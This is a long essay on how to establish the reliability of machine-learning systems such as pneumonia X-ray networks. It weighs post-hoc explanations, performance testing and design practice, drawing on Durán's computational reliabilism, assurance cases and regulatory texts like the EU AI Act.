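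Explanations are also easier to interpret at that stage. The tester in the planted-fault example suspects 80% of the networks that use a shortcut and 30% of those that don't. If only 10 networks in 100 use one, fewer than a quarter of her suspicions are right. If she examines only networks that have already failed an external test, and 70 in 100 of these use a shortcut, she will suspect 56 of those 70 and 9 of the other 30, so 86% of her suspicions will be right. More of them are right because the external test has already removed most of the sound networks, not because the heatmaps are better.

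Explanations can still give a first warning. A model that had learned the asthma pattern could have passed every ordinary test at every hospital, and so could a model that relied on a difference in patients' positions, if all the hospitals shared that difference. In such cases an explanation, or an expert who questions the data, may be the only warning before someone is harmed. But the absence of a warning doesn't show that a system is safe. The first readable model of the pneumonia data did not reveal the chest pain pattern, and people looking at heatmaps missed the padding.

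### Failures that nobody found

These cases can't show how often each method works. Researchers are more likely to publish a heatmap that reveals a copyright tag than one that reveals nothing, and companies have reasons to keep failures private. Some of the researchers were also demonstrating their own methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in the same paper, and Caruana and colleagues were presenting their readable model.

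External tests rarely expose a shortcut that works at every hospital, and heatmaps seldom help people find one they can't see or name. A shortcut with both properties could stay in use without appearing in any case report. The copyright tag went unnoticed for almost a decade and the chest pain pattern for about two decades, but such delays can be measured only for faults that somebody eventually found.

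A better estimate would require a random sample of systems already in use. Separate teams could examine each system, some using explanations, some using external tests and some using both, and record the failures they suspect before sharing their findings. Following the systems for several years would then show which suspicions were right and which failures every team had missed.

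## Design practice or performance metrics: what establishes reliability

A hospital deciding whether to buy the pneumonia network can't observe it for several years to see which failures occur. It has to rely on records of how the network performed on test films and of how the developers specified, built, checked and maintained it. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which kind of record should count for more.

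The case for measurement is that a reliable system gives correct outputs, so the outputs are the most direct evidence of reliability. Any other fact about the system matters only if it helps to predict them. Epic's original sepsis model showed that a sound-looking design doesn't guarantee good results. London's case for validation supports this view, as does much of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly 50 researchers. The paper calls for qualified experts to test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and to certify its performance, instead of explaining the system to its users after the fact. It criticizes explanations meant to win users' trust but accepts that the same tools can help developers find bugs.

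The case for design practice starts from the weaknesses of performance metrics. Developers choose the test cases, the measure and which version of the network to report, and each choice can raise the score without making the network more useful. The benchmark may be faulty, and the 3/n bound implies that no practical test can rule out very rare failures. People may also use the system in conditions that don't exist yet. Careful specification, checking and maintenance are supposed to give people a reason to expect good results in untested cases.

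### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the most developed philosophical account on the design side. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it from computer simulations to algorithms in general. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, even if she knows nothing about the retina.

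In Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the algorithm reached it. To count as reliable, an algorithm must give true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. People must also have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators, which are methods, metrics, skills or practices that give reason to think an algorithm reliable.

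"Most of the time" refers to a propensity, not a track record, so a network that has never processed a patient's film can already be reliable. The marker-reading network has an excellent record at the first hospital but a poor propensity to be right elsewhere. Durán called the theory frequentist in an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, and now says that the choice between the two interpretations makes no difference to his argument. It does matter to the hospital, which needs to know the propensity. A track record doesn't measure that directly, so other kinds of evidence may be relevant.

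Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One type, technical performance, includes accuracy and error rates, as well as how the developers collected their data, chose the architecture and handled errors. His example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent harm when the software failed.

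Indicators of scientific practice concern the knowledge that goes into an algorithm. In 2020 a team used BenevolentAI, a program that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The program incorporated accepted knowledge about how genes, diseases and drugs are related. Durán imagines a similar program that proposes a drug from data analysis alone. He argues that researchers would have less justification for believing its proposal until they had connected it to medical knowledge and run clinical trials.

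He calls the third type the social construction of reliability. Its indicators are ordinary forms of scrutiny, such as debate, replication and testing by others, although the name suggests that a system becomes reliable because people agree that it is. After the baricitinib proposal, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, and the team largely accepted the concern for certain patients.

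Metrics are therefore one indicator among several. Durán considers good technical performance and expert knowledge both necessary for justification, but neither sufficient.

The twin programs illustrate how much to believe in a drug before a trial. A drug with a plausible mechanism is more likely to work than one without, though it may still fail. After a large trial, it would hardly matter which program had suggested the drug.

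It is also unclear whether the indicators are evidence of reliability or part of what reliability is. Suppose two teams, one careful and one lucky, produce identical networks. The networks will give the same output for every film, so as long as nobody changes them, they must be equally reliable. The careful team's history gives a buyer more reason to expect good results, but it can't improve those results. Durán does count maintenance as part of the process, and the networks may well differ in reliability after updates, because the lucky team is unlikely to be lucky every time.

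### A classifier that was supposed to recognise criminals

Durán's main argument against relying on metrics is based on a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang presented in 2016. They trained it on about 1,850 identity photos, some 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network classified each face as criminal or non-criminal, with an AUC of 0.954.

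Durán reads this as the network being right about 95% of the time, but an AUC measures how well the scores rank the photos, not the share of correct answers. If the two groups were the same size and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 88% of the photos correctly.

To check whether the network had got its high score by fitting noise, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. The original score therefore reflected some real difference between the two sets of photos, but the check can't show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Suppose the two sets had come from different offices, each with its own camera. A network that detected the camera would score well with the true labels and fail with random ones, as this network did. Wu and Zhang also tried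 to rule out the effects of lighting, angle and clothing, but such checks only cover the differences that somebody has thought of.

Durán's objection would apply even if the photos were perfectly matched. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and nothing about these went into the network. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". On his account, the classifier has only one of the indicators of reliability, technical performance, so its users have no justification for believing its classifications.

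A defender of metrics can reply that Wu and Zhang measured the wrong thing. Their labels recorded convictions and police searches, not crimes, so they missed people who had committed a crime without getting caught. They also tested the network on a dataset in which about 40% of the people were labeled "criminals". Suppose the network classifies 88% of each group correctly, and the police use it in a town where one person in 100 has a conviction. About 93% of the people it flags would have no conviction. Testing the network under the conditions of use would have revealed this problem without requiring a theory of crime.

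The reply is correct but incomplete, because somebody has to know enough about courts and policing to see that a conviction is the wrong label. This is a strong case for using expert judgement to choose the test, but the classifier gives little support to the further claim that design practice can replace testing.

### Whether indicators indicate anything

If good record-keeping is an indicator of reliability, networks with good records should work more often than networks without them. Testing this requires data on outcomes. Suppose a regulator follows 100 networks after hospitals install them, and 60 work well while 40 fail. Developers had kept full records of the training data for 48 of the networks that worked and 16 of those that failed. So 75% of the networks with full records worked, compared with 33% of the others. But if developers had kept full records for 32 of the failures, only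 60% of the networks with full records would have worked. That is the same as the share for all 100 networks, so the records would not have helped the regulator predict which networks would work.

Durán's partial answer is that practices with visible success tend to endure, while less successful ones tend to die out. This is itself an appeal to outcomes, and practices can also survive because they are cheap or customary, as radical mastectomy did for decades. Still, the outcomes can come from other systems, so a buyer can use evidence about a practice from a hundred earlier networks to learn something about a new network that has no record of its own. This is an advantage over testing each network in isolation, but it has limits, as Littlewood and Strigini's calculation about developers' track records shows.

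Durán also concedes that he has no rule for ordering or weighing the indicators when they conflict, and says that their weight depends on the context. Combining them is hard even when they agree. In the first version of the example, full records double the odds that a network works, from 60:40 to 48:16. Suppose an outside code review also doubles the odds. If the two practices are independent, a network with both has odds of 6 to 1, or about an 86% chance of working. But if the same careful teams do both, the review adds little, and even twenty indicators may be evidence only that a team is careful.

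Poor test results sometimes clearly outweigh good design practice. If a network misses a third of the pneumonia cases in a large, representative test at the hospital that wants to use it, even perfect documentation can't compensate. Design indicators matter most where such a test is impossible.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explanations solve the problem of opacity, because the program that produces the explanation is usually opaque too. A doctor who sees a heatmap understands the heatmap program no better than the network. But by Durán and Jongsma's own theory, a person doesn't need to see inside a process to rely on it. So an opaque heatmap method would still qualify as an indicator of reliability if it had a good record of identifying networks that later failed. The experiments with planted faults are the kind of evidence that would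 decide this, and so far they suggest that heatmaps are a weak indicator.

Durán and Jongsma think doctors need more than a reliable system to decide what to do. They consider a justified belief in the output necessary for acting on it but not sufficient, because doctors also have to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient.

### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another objection to reliabilism. Suppose a program that matches faces to crime scenes is right almost every time, but once places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. That error barely changes how often the program is correct, yet Humphreys thinks it can be bad enough that people should stop calling the program reliable.

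*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors occur when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Validation on passport photos is an inadequate indicator for a face-matching program once people start wearing surgical masks. For the criminal-face classifier, accuracy was the incorrect indicator. An indicator was missing for NarxCare, a system that flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had considered this possibility when assessing the system's reliability.

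This is a useful way to organise an investigation, but it is a weak defence of the theory, because after any disaster somebody can name a check that would have prevented it. The indicators would protect people only if developers had to name them beforehand and systems that passed those checks then had fewer serious errors.

Durán's example of the Ariane 5 rocket shows that this is sometimes possible. About 37 seconds into its flight in 1996, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. The number for its horizontal velocity had become too large for the space allotted to it in the guidance software. Engineers had reused that software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking it against the new rocket's different trajectory. Its excellent record on Ariane 4 did not show that it would work under the new conditions. An engineer could have predicted the failure without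 a launch by comparing the software's built-in limit with the planned trajectory, or by running the old code in a simulation with the new velocities.

The developers of a trained network can record which scanners and patients they trained it on, but they can't look up in its code the conditions under which it will stop working. An explanation that identified those conditions would be very valuable, but a heatmap provides much less than that.

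Durán also wants to excuse errors caused by bad luck, such as a one-off hardware fault. His test is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test would excuse almost no errors in most classifiers, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input.

### More reliable than whom?

Reliabilism seems to give a simple rule for a doctor who disagrees with a network, which is to follow whichever is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that which one is more reliable can depend on the group of patients used to compare them.

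Suppose the hospital compares the network with its radiologists on 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Network correct | Radiologists correct |
|---|---|---|
| 800 aged under 80 | 94% | 90% |
| 200 aged 80 or over | 84% | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 92% | 90% |

An 85-year-old patient belongs to the hospital's whole population, for which the network performs better, and to the group of older patients, for which the radiologists perform better. She may also belong to a smaller group, such as older patients with heart failure, for which the network could again be better. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to base the comparison on one of these groups rather than the others.

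The narrower group is more informative about the patient, so the doctor should prefer it as long as it contains enough people. But groups soon become too small as they get narrower. If the test included only 20 older patients with heart failure and the network was right about 17 of them, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. That range is too wide to be much use, so the doctor has to fall back on what she knows about the disease and the network. It would help to know whether the network confuses fluid from heart failure with pneumonia, which an explanation might suggest and a set of test films could confirm.

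### Models that change after approval

A metric describes one version of a system. Developers often retrain models because patients, equipment and record-keeping change, and Hatherley points out that a retrained model can give a different output from its predecessor for the same patient. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can also get different diagnoses for identical cases. Even experts can't say why the new version's output differs from the old one's, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity.

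An update can cause harm even when it raises accuracy. Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a system, and Hatherley cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which updates upset what users had learned, so that people and system together did worse until the users adjusted. The same researchers proposed a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

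Suppose the old network is right about 90 of 100 films and the new one about 92. If the new one corrects all 10 of the old mistakes but makes 8 new ones, its compatibility is 82/90, or 91%. Accuracy rises by two points, but a doctor who has learned when to trust the old network now faces eight errors in cases where she no longer checks for them.

Ordinary post-hoc explanations don't help much here, because they describe the current version of a model without comparing it with the previous one. Hatherley considers explanations that would make this comparison, such as why the new version diagnoses pneumonia where the old one diagnosed heart failure. There has been little research on such explanations, and he expects them to share the faults of other post-hoc methods, including the risk that users will accept a plausible rationalisation. He also considers short reports telling users what changed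 in each update, but these would describe the model's general behaviour, not the case in front of the doctor.

Frequent updates strengthen the argument for looking at design practice. A hospital can't repeat a randomised trial every month, so it depends on the developer's procedure for testing each new version, limiting new errors and withdrawing bad updates. This procedure outlasts any single version, but again, only results from continuous monitoring can show whether it works.

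### Neither instruments nor experts

Durán compares his indicators to people's reasons for relying on a microscope: its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what the users report. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that deep learning doesn't fit the familiar models of justified reliance.

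Some instruments work through a physical process. A mercury thermometer is reliable because mercury expands predictably with heat. Others, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory, and scientists can examine the principles behind it. A trained network fits neither description, because no physical law ties its score to pneumonia and nobody can state the general rules that its weights carry out.

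Scientists also rely on experts. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is sound only because somebody has checked the proof. Duede argues that nobody could examine a network's reasons for its outputs, even if it had any. Heatmaps don't supply those reasons, because they only estimate how the output would respond to changes in the input, and the reader has to guess why.

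He also doesn't think a test record is enough to establish reliability. Deep learning's past success in general is weak evidence that a particular network is reliable, partly because nobody sees the many failed attempts. A good score on held-out data is better evidence, but networks with equal scores can behave differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, and too varied for any test set to contain them all.

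Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these models. He thinks interpretability research may offer a new kind of justification, since it applies observation and experiment to the model itself, but he describes this work as promising and not yet robust. He also accepts that opacity does no harm where someone can verify the output independently.

His argument shows that a good test score on data from the original source is not enough to establish reliability. It is weaker when a network has also passed external tests, stress tests and a randomised trial, which all measure performance without examining the network's rules. Such a network still lacks a stated limit beyond which people should stop relying on it, which a theory of how it works would provide.

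### Certifying the process

Engineers have argued for decades about whether design practice or measured performance establishes reliability, and in some industries they had to settle on an answer. Nobody can test aircraft software for a billion hours, so regulators ask developers to show that they followed a demanding process. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) outline this process in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. Developers define the requirements, including those for safety, then design the software, write the code and test it in stages as they put the parts together. At each stage they verify that the result still meets the key requirements. Industry standards set out what developers must do.

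The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, sets more objectives for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft than for software whose failure would be a nuisance. At the most demanding level, tests must show that each condition in the code can affect the decision it belongs to. Such tests suit code made of explicit rules, but they would reveal little about an X-ray network, whose code is short and repetitive and whose behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights.

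Machine learning developers train a model, measure its performance and adjust it until the results are good enough. According to McDermid and colleagues, the standards that existed in 2021 gave no basis for assuring the safety of systems developed this way. They thought it unlikely that assurance for machine learning would ever become as rigorous as for conventional software, and that explanations might therefore come to play a greater part. This is a reason to want good explanations, but it doesn't show that the available ones can fill that role.

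The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman took the process view furthest for AI. In 2020 he published 15 recommendations for software teams, their managers and outside bodies. He asked teams to adopt audit trails, established engineering workflows, verification and validation, tests for bias, and user interfaces that explain the system. He asked managers to build a safety culture, with open reporting of failures and near misses, and outside bodies to provide independent oversight. Shneiderman thus treats explanation as one of the practices that lead to reliable systems. But he also includes testing, so even a strong advocate of good process doesn't propose to do without measured results. He doesn't say in the list how much each practice contributes, and Durán's theory has the same gap.

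### An assurance argument taken apart

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or fit for a stated use. Its advantage over a checklist is that developers must say what each piece of evidence is for. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations could become a key part of such cases before deployment, helping to justify the choice of model and data to a regulator. After deployment, explanations of individual outputs could help update the case.

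A simple case for the pneumonia network would make the main claim that a third hospital can safely use it to decide which films its radiologists read first, while a radiologist still reads every film. The developers might support this claim with five smaller ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases at this hospital | A test on the hospital's own films | Nothing |
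| It doesn't rely on markers or other local cues | Tests with cues removed, added or swapped | Suggestions of cues to test |
| The training data cover this hospital's patients and scanners | Records of how people chose and prepared the data | A hint that some group or scanner is treated differently |
| A low score doesn't lead radiologists to overlook pneumonia | An experiment with radiologists | A benefit only if the experiment shows one |
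| Performance will hold up after approval | Monitoring, and a procedure for updates | A list of changes to watch for |

For the first claim, suppose the network detects 470 of 500 confirmed cases at the hospital. Its true detection rate is then probably between 92% and 96%, and no heatmap could strengthen or weaken the claim.

Explanations are best suited to the second claim. If the heatmaps highlight a corner of the film, the developers know what to remove, but heatmaps that highlight only the lungs support the claim only a little. A regulator should therefore ask what the developers did after looking at the heatmaps.

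McDermid and colleagues argue that the third claim depends on people. An explanation method can show that a network gives a feature a large weight, but not that the weight is justified. To justify it, someone has to defend the decisions about data and training that produced it. If the network gives elderly patients low scores because the training set contained few of them, the developers have to justify using that training set.

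Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians is a reason for caution about the fourth claim. Given its result, an assurance case that cited heatmaps as a safeguard would be incomplete without an experiment of its own.

Explanations may be most useful for the fifth claim. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that has learned to diagnose COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus then mutates, and those symptoms become less typical. Someone who knows that the model uses them can foresee that its performance will drop, while someone who knows only its past accuracy will find out from its errors. Similarly, a hospital that knew its network was sensitive to image sharpness would retest it before replacing a scanner.

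Only the tests in this case show that the network detects pneumonia. Without the explanations, the first claim would be just as well supported, but the others would be somewhat weaker or harder to investigate.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both kinds of evidence for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's limits, its foreseeable risks and any capacity to provide information that helps explain its output.

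Because of the words "where applicable", Article 13 doesn't require a post-hoc explanation of every output. Nor does an explanation count as proof of accuracy, which a separate article covers. A provider could meet much of Article 13 by clearly describing what the system is for, how well it performs for different groups and when it fails. But the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, without specifying how accurate a pneumonia network has to be. A provider who reports a flattering metric from an unrepresentative test would come closer to meeting the Act's wording than its purpose.

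The International Medical Device Regulators Forum took a similar approach in 2025, when it published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Several concern the process, such as using expertise from different fields, following good software engineering and keeping training data separate from test data. Others concern results, such as testing under clinically relevant conditions, considering how the person and the system perform together, and monitoring the system after deployment. Users should also get clear information, which can include how the system arrives at its output. The principles don't set pass marks, so, as with Durán's indicators, a regulator still has to decide how to weigh them when a device meets eight of the ten.

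### How organisations have used explanations

In the best-known study of practice, from 2020, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used or planned to use explanations. They found that most deployed explanations were for machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than for the people the models affected. The study predates language models becoming common products, so it can't show what organisations do now. But it fits the case reports, in which explanations were most useful to people who could follow up a suspicion with a test.

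Explanations made for other users were often basic. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, selected from 165 articles. He graded them by the kind of help they gave, from pointing out surface features, through showing examples of success and failure, to letting users explore the system and adapt the explanation to their needs. Most gave the simpler kinds of help or weren't interactive, although he judged interactive explanations the most useful for making sense of a system. Examples of failure deserve more attention than they got, because a doctor who sees ten films that the network misdiagnosed learns something about its reliability that she couldn't learn from a heatmap of a correct diagnosis.
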